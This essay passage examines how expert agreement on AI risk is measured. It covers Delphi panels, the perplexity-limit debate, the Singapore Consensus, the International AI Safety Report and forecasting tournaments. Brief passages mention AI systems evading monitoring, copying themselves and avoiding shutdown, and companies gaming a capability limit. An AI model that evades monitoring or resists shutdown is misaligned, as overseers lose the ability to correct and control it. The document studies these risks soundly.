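Alaga and colleagues name two main drawbacks. The study would take a lot of time and coordination, so few people might respond, and panellists might move towards the grades of "leading" experts instead of following the strongest arguments. The workshop creates the second problem because it weakens anonymity, as the live discussion in SaferAI's panels did. A written discussion under pseudonyms would preserve more anonymity, though in a field this small some people would recognise one another's arguments.

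Another problem is that some criteria depend on facts outsiders can't see. One is whether the staff who carry out the framework are protected from interference by, for example, the product team. A panel with only the published policy might agree on a grade quickly, but the grade would probably reflect the company's reputation. Another proposed method is to use auditors with access to confidential documents and staff, who would have a better chance of finding out. The rubric also includes whether relevant experts agree that the framework would work, so a Delphi panel would partly be judging its own agreement. The paper counts such agreement as weaker evidence than experiments or case studies.

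The only grades in the paper are samples for five unnamed frameworks. They illustrate the format and did not come from a Delphi study.

### The argument over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure between compute and capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. He wanted them to commit to common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a set milestone.

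A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. If it gave the three words that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric average is 1/4 and the perplexity is the inverse, 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss. They measure it after pretraining, when the model learns from a huge body of text, and before reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for things like solving problems and writing working code.

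Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute as a basis for limits. A training method that reaches the same ability with fewer operations can keep a model under a compute limit, but it still lowers the model's perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits.

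Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as the basis for a limit. The first is that it misses everything reinforcement learning adds. As Faisal reports, Kaplan showed this with older OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's version of a general index of AI capabilities:

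| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model.

The other two drawbacks concern how companies would react. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan thinks developers could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model. They might also focus more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions.

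Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of gaming a perplexity limit. A very capable model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to words that do occur. They expect auditors to notice anything so crude, and they think the limits would still be worth having, since a standard that doesn't cover reinforcement learning can be extended later. But they also think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further training. If so, a perplexity limit alone would come too late to prevent that.

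The two companies' positions are closer than they appear in the exchange. Pachocki asked for measurements besides perplexity, and Kaplan would track capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Neither wants to rely on a single proxy, and the experts reached a similar conclusion about compute in 2024. Both proposals come from companies that the limits would bind, a conflict of interest that worried those experts.

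Nobody has shown which perplexity score corresponds to which danger, and Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A week after Pachocki's essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Verification and enforcement were among the things the 2024 participants wanted most.

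Kaplan suggests placing outside auditors inside the companies. The auditors would still have to decide what counts as gaming, and Larsen and colleagues warn that this may be unclear. A company might have sound technical reasons to change how its models split text into pieces, and the change would also affect its score.

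## Consensus reports drafted and signed by experts

Much of what people call expert consensus on AI comes from reports rather than surveys. Experts comment on drafts, the organisers revise the text, and the finished report lists the experts' names. This method can bring together rivals who would not complete a three-round questionnaire, but it leaves much less evidence of what each person thinks.

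### The first Singapore Consensus

Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, told Euronews (2025) that the February 2025 AI summit in Paris had wrongly suggested that people don't agree about AI safety. On 26 April, Singapore's government held its own meeting. More than 100 people from 11 countries came, including staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, researchers from American and Chinese universities, and people from government safety institutes and campaign groups.

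The organisers wanted to show that experts agreed. On its web page, the Singapore Conference on AI says the resulting document "aims to demonstrate substantial consensus" on which areas of technical safety research matter. A process meant to measure agreement would probably have started with a vote.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) began as a consultation draft by a planning committee of eight. They based it on the first International AI Safety Report and about a dozen existing research agendas, including some by AI companies. They sent the draft to all participants for comment, then revised it several times as more comments arrived in writing and in person. The final version came out on 8 May, 12 days after the meeting.

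Because participants were commenting on an existing text, a topic in the first draft was likely to stay unless someone objected, while a missing topic would be added only if someone asked for it. Organisers of a Delphi study have similar influence over which topics are included, but their panel rates each item. Song and colleagues mention no vote. They write that the text brings together "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers", but in describing the process they don't define broad consensus or say how many comments they rejected.

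Contributing to the text commits a person to very little. The contributors took part as individuals, so an OpenAI researcher's name on the list doesn't bind OpenAI. It isn't clear that even the researcher agrees with every priority. Some papers with many authors include a disclaimer about this, such as the statement in a Carnegie Endowment paper (2024) on international AI science that authorship "does not imply agreement with every point". But in *Strengthening global AI safety*, officials from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote that the Consensus "reflects shared priorities of over 100 AI experts", which treats everyone who attended and commented as having agreed.

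The choice of subject also made agreement easier. The Consensus covers technical research on making AI more trustworthy and leaves out AI policy. It emphasises "areas of mutual interest", meaning work that competitors lose little by sharing, as Boeing and Airbus do with safety information. A researcher who wants strict licensing and one who opposes any new law can both want better tests for dangerous abilities. Song and colleagues list carefully defined risk thresholds as an area of mutual interest, although experts in the 2024 survey gave only mild support to each way of justifying such thresholds.

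### What changed in the second edition

Singapore held a second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026, with more than 100 participants from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), published in July, updated the 2025 text through the same kind of comment rounds. The committee kept its eight members and added six, including an IMDA official and a representative of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies.

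The first edition divided research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. The second edition added a fourth area, societal resilience, which had been a subsection of the third area. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues explain that growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. They also added a guide for policymakers and a companion report on AI agents. The companion report sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. It goes beyond research priorities to cover how companies should manage their products. According to the report, the evidence for the principles varies considerably in maturity.

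Only about a third of the people named in the first edition appear in the second, so differences between the two texts could come from new evidence, people changing their minds, or a change in who took part. A Delphi study that kept a third of its panel would have the same problem, but its records would show how the remaining members had changed their ratings.

The guide for policymakers lists about 35 priorities under seven headings, such as cyber misuse and child safety, and doesn't rank them. The executive summary highlights three broad themes, but these cover much of the list. The guide is therefore little help to a funder who can afford five projects. This matters because Singapore's digital minister has welcomed offers to fund projects that the Consensus prioritises (Teo, 2026, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*). Ranking the Singapore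 priorities might have revealed as wide a spread as Saeri and colleagues found when they asked their panel for its top concerns.

The second edition also contains alarming forecasts, including that a "major, AI-enabled biological attack may be possible within months or years." An expert who puts the chance of such an attack at 1 percent and another who puts it at 40 percent could both accept that statement.

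### How the International AI Safety Report records disagreement

The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it poses. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. For the second edition, published in February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) first sent drafts to specialists, then sent a fuller draft to a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, and to senior advisers, companies and civil society groups. The writers adopted comments "where appropriate". According to a disclaimer, the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, including Bengio.

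Unlike the Singapore Consensus, the Report had a published rule for settling disputes from the start. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which set out the procedures for the first edition, required the chair to seek agreement within the panel and gave the chair the final decision if the panel could not agree. Panel members who still disagreed could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

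The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (May 2024) has a section called "Differing views", which records objections from one panel member, Ireland's Ciarán Seoighe. Seoighe objects that the tone is excessively negative and could weaken the report's influence on policymakers. Seoighe also asked for later editions to cover human rights assessments and AI's effects on areas such as education and democracy. Readers can't tell whether the other members, about 30, agreed with the text, had no time to object, or preferred not to object publicly on behalf of a country.

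The 2026 edition lists no such section in its contents and instead describes disagreements among experts in the text itself. On the possibility that people might lose control of AI, it reports that some experts think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible, while others find them implausible. It attributes the dispute to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave, and how people will deploy it. This explanation is more useful to a researcher than a median would be, because it identifies what evidence might change people's minds. But "some experts" could mean 5 percent or 60 percent of the field, and the six works cited for the first view and four for the second don't settle which, since citations are not a sample of expert opinion.

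The United States backed the first edition but not the second, probably more because of American policy than because of the quality of the evidence.

### Statements and codes that people sign

In the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a small group of senior scientists from China and the West meet for a few days and issue a joint statement. They met near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice in September 2024, and in Shanghai in July 2025. The Dialogues' website lists the statements each person signed. Andrew Yao, a Chinese computer scientist, signed the first three, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, signed those from Beijing and Venice.

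Signatories of these statements endorse specific demands. The first statement, reproduced by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, calls on governments to "rein in reckless competition". The Venice statement, which Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reprints, would require developers to show their national authorities that their systems won't cross red lines, such as copying or improving themselves autonomously. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, with several times as many contributors, lists defining such red lines as a research priority. A small group whose members already share most of their views can agree on stronger wording than a large, varied group.

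The documents also share many authors. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, credits the first Dialogues statement to 19 people. Six of them later sat on Singapore's 14-member committee, including Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report. Agreement between the three is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

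Companies signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted. The experts wrote three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and took written comments from a large group of companies, academics and civil society organisations. The European Commission published the final version in July 2025. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so dissent was public and, in xAI's case, specific to parts of the text. But the signatures show what companies were willing to promise, not whether the experts who commented thought the code was good.

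| | Are participants named? | Record of each person's view | Rule for deciding agreement | Visible dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study | Sometimes, but not beside their answers | Ratings for each item and round, usually held by the organisers | A percentage, ideally set in advance | Size of the minority, often with its reasons |
| Singapore Consensus | Yes | None published | None stated | None |
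| International AI Safety Report | Yes | Only objections that members ask to have noted | The chair decides | Described in the text; one named objector in 2024 |
| Dialogues statements | Yes | One signature for the whole text | Willingness to sign | None, apart from missing names |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign are named | Companies' signatures, in one case for a single chapter | The drafters settle the text and each company decides whether to sign | Public refusals by companies |

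The categories can be mixed. For the UN's planned scientific panel on AI, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that an advisory council aim for consensus on the final report but be able to approve it by a two-thirds majority. Each amendment would also need a two-thirds majority. This would set a clear rule for agreeing on a negotiated text without making the participants anonymous.

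### What percentages and signatures each hide

Suppose 100 experts sign a report that recommends ten measures. If each signer privately rejects one measure and the objections are spread evenly, every measure has 90 percent support. If instead 70 signers accept everything and the other 30 all reject the same three measures, seven measures have full support and three have 70 percent. The signed report would look the same in both cases, but a Delphi study with an 80 percent criterion would accept all ten measures in the first case and seven in the second.

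A list of signatures also doesn't show how many people were asked to sign. If 40 people read a draft and 15 decline, the published list has 25 names, the same number as if the organisers had asked only 25 people and all had agreed.

The percentages from an anonymous panel don't show who agreed. If 85 percent of the panel supports a measure, the other 15 percent might include everyone who would have to carry it out. The names on a signed report let readers check whether people from competing companies or countries accepted the same text. Journalists can also ask signers what they meant, and signers may be more careful than someone filling out a questionnaire because their reputations are at stake.

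Drafting can also fix unclear wording. Someone commenting on a draft that used "future-proof", the ambiguous term in the 2024 threshold survey, could have asked for a clearer word. But drafters can also end an argument by choosing a phrase vague enough for both sides to accept, and readers of the finished text can't tell which happened.

### A survey followed by a meeting

Medical researchers often combine the two approaches when they write reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what a published study should include. A large panel rates possible items in a Delphi survey, and then a smaller group meets to settle the final list. *Development of the ChatGPT, Generative Artificial Intelligence and Natural Large Language Models* (Cacciamani, Eppler and colleagues, 2023) gives a detailed plan of this kind for CANGARU, a proposed set of rules on using tools like ChatGPT in academic work.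 The rules would cover what researchers shouldn't do with such tools, what they should disclose, and what they should report when the tools are the subject of a study.

The team planned to collect possible rules from the research literature, the policies of leading journals and publishers, and its own members. At least 200 panellists would then rate them anonymously on a five-point scale, in up to three rounds. Rules with at least 80 percent support would go to the meeting without another vote. Panellists would vote again on rules that the team had reworded after their comments, and the team would decide whether borderline rules should also go to the meeting.

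The 80 percent threshold is ambiguous. The protocol describes it as "strong agreement (≥80% endorsement)", but the rating scale has separate points for strong and mild agreement. If 60 percent of panellists agree strongly with a rule and 25 percent agree mildly, its support could be counted as 60 or 85 percent. Panellists can also choose "unable/unwilling to answer". If 40 of 200 do so and 130 of the rest support the rule, support is 81 percent of those who answered but 65 percent of the panel. The protocol doesn't specify which figure to use.

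The rule also decides only what reaches the meeting automatically. The people at the meeting could change the wording of rules that had passed and reconsider ones that had failed. After a trial of the guidelines, the core team could still add, merge or remove rules if the meeting participants approved. This flexibility is useful because a good rule may fail in the survey over one badly chosen word. But it means that a rule in the final guidelines might have had the support of only half the panel. Readers would need to see the survey result beside each final rule, with a note of any later change in wording. Otherwise they could attribute to the 200 people surveyed decisions that a much smaller group made face to face, without anonymity.

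More than three years later, no finished CANGARU guideline seems to have appeared. Other teams have completed guidelines with similar methods. *Reporting guideline for chatbot health advice studies* describes a modified Delphi with 531 people, three meetings of a 48-member panel, and a trial, which produced a checklist of 12 items and 39 sub-items. *Reporting guideline for the use of Generative Artificial intelligence tools*, which covers medical research, describes a process of two Delphi rounds and online meetings involving 51 experts from 26 countries. CANGARU was meant to serve every academic discipline and gain the support of publishers and journals in all of them, which may be why it has taken longer.

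## Experiments on feedback and anonymity

The CANGARU plan puts proposed rules through anonymous rounds and then a meeting, on the assumption that each stage improves them. Researchers have tested parts of that assumption since the 1960s, usually by asking groups questions with known answers and checking whether their answers become more accurate after they exchange opinions. Delphi panels have generally done better than ordinary meetings, though some of the differences are small. The experiments also show that panelists can reach agreement without their answers becoming more accurate.

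### How agreement can grow without accuracy

Suppose four experts put the chance of a major AI-enabled cyberattack next year at 2, 5, 10 and 40 percent. The median is 7.5 percent and the range is 38 points. The organisers send everyone the median, and each expert moves halfway towards it only because the others disagree. The new answers are 4.75, 6.25, 8.75 and 23.75 percent. The range has halved to 19 points, and two more exchanges like this would cut it to less than 5, but the median stays at 7.5 percent throughout.

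If the true chance is 40 percent, the group's answer is 32.5 points too low both before and after the feedback. The only expert who was right has moved halfway to the wrong answer, but a report that gave only the final answers would make the panel appear to be converging.

If everyone moves the same share *w* of the way to the median, the spread shrinks to (1 − *w*) times its old size. Everyone stays on the same side of the median, so the median doesn't change.

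The average can become more accurate if the best-informed experts move least. If the expert who said 40 percent has good information and doesn't move, while the other three move halfway to the median, the average rises from 14.25 to 14.9 percent. When all four moved halfway, it fell to 10.9 percent, because the best-informed expert was furthest from the median and so moved the most.

The median is harder to improve. If people only move part of the way towards it, the median of an odd-numbered panel can't change, and that of an even-numbered panel can shift only within the gap between the two middle answers. For a larger change, some people have to cross the median, for example because they learn a new fact or notice a mistake on a second reading. New facts or corrected mistakes like these probably raised the median in RAND's bomb study.

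### What RAND's students did with feedback

Real groups do somewhat better than the simple model. In 1968, Dalkey and colleagues at RAND asked students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, almanac questions such as how many telephones there were in Africa in 1965. The students didn't know the answers but knew enough to make an estimate. Fourteen groups of 11 to 30 people gave about 13,000 answers in all, and between rounds they saw the median and quartiles.

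In the second round, answers moved closer to the median and individual scores improved a lot. The medians improved much less, though more than half became more accurate. The model predicts much of the individual improvement, because people whose first guesses were far from the median improved by moving towards it. It doesn't explain why the medians improved.

Dalkey found that how much students changed their estimates depended on how far those estimates were from the true answer as well as from the median. The students couldn't see the true answer, so the most likely reason is that those who knew something relevant changed their estimates less than those who were guessing.

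Dalkey could check this only because an almanac contained the answers. On a panel about AI risk, we can't tell from the ratings alone whether an expert who refuses to change their answer knows something the others don't or has defended the same figure in public for years.

The RAND data also support the common belief that a group is more likely to be right when its members independently give similar answers. Across many questions, the average error rose in proportion to the spread of the first-round answers. The relationship was weak for individual questions, with a correlation of 0.26, so the spread accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in error. The groups' errors were also larger than they would have been if the answers had simply scattered around the truth, so members must have shared some mistakes.

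All of this concerns answers people gave before seeing anyone else's, so a study that publishes only its final ratings leaves out the more informative first-round ratings.

### Panels that received false feedback

If people changed their answers only because feedback taught them something, false feedback would have little lasting effect. A 1970s experiment tested this on US Air Force officers studying for a business degree. Two groups of thirty judged the same thirty factual statements in a Delphi. Each group received falsified statistics about a different fifteen statements and true statistics about the rest, so comparing the two groups' answers to each statement showed the effect of the falsification.

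The experimenter largely steered the officers to the chosen answers, and did so more successfully with additional rounds. A second study, in which officers answered questions of value instead of fact, produced similar results.

The false figures also affected how the answers converged and how stable they became. This is a problem for organisers who stop a Delphi once answers stabilise, because their own summary may have caused some of the stability. The officers who received false feedback became less confident overall, whatever their initial confidence, which suggests that some changed their answers without being convinced.

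Honest mistakes by organisers can have the same effect as invented statistics. A software error that reversed a scale, or a summary that exaggerated a minority view, could move a panel in the wrong direction, and later rounds might make the error worse instead of correcting it. Organisers can guard against this by publishing the exact feedback alongside the first-round answers, as Saeri and colleagues did for one risk in their supplement.

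Air Force officers may be more inclined than academics to follow a group, and these officers probably cared little about the thirty statements. The experiment therefore can't show how readily specialists would follow an invented majority opinion on a subject they have argued about for years.

### Feedback of numbers and feedback of facts

RAND experiments reported in *The Delphi Method, IV* (Dalkey, Brown and Cochran, 1970) compared different kinds of honest feedback. Groups answered 20 general knowledge questions and then revised their answers. Participants who learned their own percentile within the group did no better than those who saw the median and quartiles. When the organisers added a relevant fact to the median and quartiles, participants changed more of their answers, and accuracy rose by a statistically significant amount.

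A fact can show panellists that their estimates are wrong. For the question about telephones in Africa, a useful fact might be the number of telephones in Egypt. Anyone whose estimate for the whole continent was lower would have to raise it, whatever the rest of the group thought. The median only shows panellists that their answer is unusual, and a well-informed panellist's answer may be unusual for good reason.

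The result favours feedback that contains reasons, but only indirectly, because Dalkey and colleagues knew the answers and could choose a fact that was true and relevant. In most Delphi studies on AI, the reasons come from the panellists, who may be wrong or repeat what everyone has already read. In SaferAI's pilot, two groups exchanged reasons and moved further apart, so at least one must have been persuaded by a misleading argument or given a sound one too much weight.

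Researchers could test the two kinds of feedback on AI questions that will soon have answers, such as a new system's score on a benchmark. They could randomly divide 120 specialists into four groups of 30 and give one group no feedback, one the median and quartiles, one only the written reasons, and one both. If the group with numbers alone converged most but predicted no better than the group without feedback, its agreement would be due to the pull towards the middle. If the groups with reasons predicted better, organisers would have evidence that reasons are worth the time it takes to collect them. The 272-expert study sent everyone both numbers and reasons, which was sensible for a ranking exercise but makes it impossible to separate their effects.

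### Delphi compared with discussion

Dalkey also compared anonymous feedback with face-to-face discussion. Ten graduate students working at RAND for the summer formed two groups of five. Each group answered ten questions by discussion and ten by questionnaire. For the questionnaires, members sat in separate cubicles and answered over four rounds. For the discussions, each group chose a leader at random, listed everything its members knew, worked out several ways of estimating the answer, and agreed on an answer if it could.

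The questionnaire median was more accurate on 13 of the 20 questions and the discussion group's answer on seven. If the methods were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven in either direction would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. Dalkey acknowledged that the result was weak on its own.

In a second experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions alone. They answered again after seeing the median and quartiles, and a third time after discussing the questions in groups of two or three. The table shows how the whole group's median changed at each step.

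| Step | More accurate | Unchanged | Less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After anonymous feedback | 8 questions | 8 | 4 |
| After discussion | 9 questions | 3 | 8 |

Discussion changed more of the medians than feedback did, but it made almost as many worse as better, even though the organisers had warned participants about the usual problems with discussion.

Dalkey also describes a study by Campbell in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. Students who used a Delphi were more accurate on 13, and those who used any method they liked were more accurate on two. Campbell then asked the teams to meet and agree on answers for four or five of the indices. The meetings made the Delphi teams' answers worse in seven of nine cases and improved the other teams' answers in six of nine. The Delphi teams may already have had most of the benefit of pooling what they knew, so that meeting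 was more likely to make their answers worse than better.

This result is a reason for caution about following a Delphi with a meeting, as CANGARU planned to do, but it rests on only nine cases. Forecasts also differ from guidelines. A forecast has a correct answer, while a guideline also needs clear wording and the support of the people who will use it. A meeting may be worth having for those reasons even if it doesn't improve accuracy.

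*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed research up to the late 1990s and found a similar pattern on a larger scale. Some studies compared Delphi panels with "statistical groups", in which researchers combine members' separate answers without any exchange between members. Delphi did better in 12 of these studies, worse in two, and tied in two. Against ordinary interacting groups, it did better in five studies, worse in one, and tied in two.

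If Delphi had no advantage, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur by chance about 1 percent of the time, and one at least as uneven as 5 to 1 about 22 percent of the time. The review is therefore stronger evidence that feedback improves on a simple median of separate answers than that anonymous questionnaires improve on meetings. Counting studies this way also gives a small difference in a small experiment the same weight as a large difference in a large one, and leaves out unpublished studies.

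The score of 12 to 2 answers part of Sackman's criticism of Delphi. Sackman wanted to replace it with more rigorous questionnaire methods, except perhaps for generating ideas informally. But Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured group procedures, so a meeting with good rules might do as well. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of anonymity, because people in a Delphi, unlike those in a meeting, also write instead of speaking, have time to think, and don't have to agree on an answer.

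Gaps in the research also make it hard to apply to expert panels. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the 1999 review, notes that few studies have checked Delphi's results against the truth, and that those studies often omit relevant details of how they were run. *Delphi: A reevaluation of research and theory* points out that laboratory versions differ from the original idea, partly because experimenters rarely control how much panellists know relative to one another.

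Laboratory studies with students could make Delphi look less useful than it is. Feedback seems to help when some members know more than others and stick to their answers, so a group of equally ignorant students can't benefit in this way. The studies could also make Delphi look more useful than it is, because students guessing at telephone numbers have no professional reputation tied to their first answer.

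### What anonymity removes and what it costs

Anonymity removes the influence of rank and the open pressure to agree, but participants can still see the majority's position from the median. The Air Force officers moved towards majorities that were both anonymous and fictitious.

Anonymity prevents panellists from telling whose opinion deserves more weight. A comment about weapons might come from a virologist or from someone who recently read an article about viruses. Dalkey found a partial remedy. Researchers could combine the students' ratings of their own knowledge of each question into a useful guide to the accuracy of the group's answer. A Delphi team could attach such a rating to each anonymous comment. It should collect the ratings before any feedback, because the officers' self-ratings drifted towards the middle of the scale in later rounds.

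Anonymity also reduces accountability. Dalkey thought it was an advantage that experts share responsibility for the group's answer, because this freed them from inhibitions. But it also lets them answer carelessly, since nobody will ask a particular panellist to defend an answer.

Panellists can ask each other questions anonymously, but a Delphi usually slows this down. In SaferAI's pilot, the panellist who had apparently misread a puzzle could correct the estimate within minutes. In a Delphi with monthly rounds, a panellist might wait weeks to do so, or never learn of the mistake. Written questions under fixed pseudonyms would be quicker, and would make each person answerable for a consistent set of views.

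### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest exchange of this kind about AI was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or other dangers to humanity. The tournament did not require consensus, and it was not a strict Delphi because participants debated in teams. Like a Delphi, it collected repeated private estimates and written reasons, and most participants stayed anonymous by using usernames.

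The organisers wanted to reward good answers to questions that nobody could check for decades, so they offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive reasons and accurately predicted the other participants' forecasts. Participants refined their forecasts and written reasons over four stages with the help of their teams.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the medians for all causes combined. The table adds the institute's figures for AI alone. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, a far more extreme event than the one in the 272-expert study.

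| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts in the last two rows are the AI specialists. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. The exchange barely changed this. Few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others.

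Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find it puzzling how little the participants' forecasts converged if they were weighing evidence methodically, because people who respect each other's judgment should treat each other's estimates as a reason to change their own. They find it less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, since embarrassing proof of error was decades away. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how much risk other people saw.

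This evidence concerns only one of the two camps. It also has a more charitable reading, because someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only after it far exceeds human ability should be calm about the next two years and alarmed about the next fifty. Participants may also have already heard most of the arguments and taken them into account, in which case hearing them again gave them no reason to change their views.

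Participants blamed the format. On the forum thread about the announcement, one recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time the question was no longer fresh, and that many written reasons seemed hasty. They felt no connection to a dozen teammates who were mostly anonymous usernames, and suggested teams of three to five. Another had wanted to set up calls to explore disagreements. Elsewhere, others complained that the persuasion was spread too thinly across 59 questions and that some answers made no sense, such as giving an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050.

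Estimates can also depend heavily on the form of the question. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was about 5 percent when the organisers asked for percentages, and about one in 15 million when they asked for odds and gave different examples. An institute employee thought that superforecasters and experts would be much less susceptible, but nobody had tested this. Forecasters working on AI extinction also received a list of seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5 percent, though the superforecasters still ended far below that figure. If a question's wording shifts a panel's first estimates, feedback can't reveal the shift, because everyone has answered the same wording.

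### The adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people, more time and live conversation. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and to agree on what evidence would change their minds. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the project had 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, all of them experts on the subject. The organisers picked them because they disagreed, so their estimates do not represent wider opinion. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

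The question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover for at least a million years. Participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing on an online platform. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other camp, and both had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

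| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |
| Mean of the sceptics | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Mean of the concerned participants | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group moved. In ratio terms, the groups moved about equally. The concerned median fell by a factor of 1.25 and the sceptical median rose by a factor of 1.2, leaving the concerned median about 170 times the sceptical one, down from 250 times at the start. Ratios may be the better measure for such small probabilities. Dalkey concluded from the pattern of the students' answers in 1968 that people making rough estimates think largely in ratios.

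The sceptics' average estimate fell, so it is doubtful that they moved towards the concerned group. Five sceptics ended higher because they had changed their view, four ended lower, and one ended higher only because of an earlier typing error. In the concerned group, six lowered their estimates and nobody raised one.

Even those reductions don't show that the sceptics persuaded anyone. Three of the six said that governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than they had expected. GPT-4 had just come out and regulators were beginning to respond. As with the RAND panel that met while the US government changed, there was no control group to separate the effect of the discussion from that of the news. Only one of the six cited something closer to the sceptics' case, a better understanding of how often other species had gone extinct after humans appeared.

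The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that misunderstanding probably did not cause the disagreement, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. However, a commenter on its post noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first argument, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. The sceptics' own leading argument was the reverse, that extinction requires many things to go wrong. People who start from these opposite assumptions can accept every later step in each other's reasoning and still reach very different conclusions.

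Suppose two experts agree that six things matter, such as whether AI systems acquire dangerous goals and whether governments react in time, and that each has an even chance of going well, independently of the others. If one expert thinks catastrophe requires all six to go badly, they would put its chance at 0.5⁶, or 1.6 percent. If the other thinks survival requires all six to go well, they would put the chance of catastrophe at 98.4 percent. Exchanging median estimates for each factor would not settle this dispute, because the experts disagree about how the factors combine.

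Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close the gap between a typical pair from opposite camps by only about 5 percent, or 1.2 points out of 22.7. Evidence that would persuade one camp often wouldn't persuade the other, since the sceptics wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, while the concerned participants cared more about progress in making AI follow human intentions.

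Some of the disagreement came from the time limit in the question. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including large falls in population or wellbeing, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30 percent and the concerned group 40 percent. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at almost all economically relevant mental work. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. A Delphi that asked only about 2100 would have recorded a conflict over whether AI is dangerous and missed that a large part of the disagreement was about timing.

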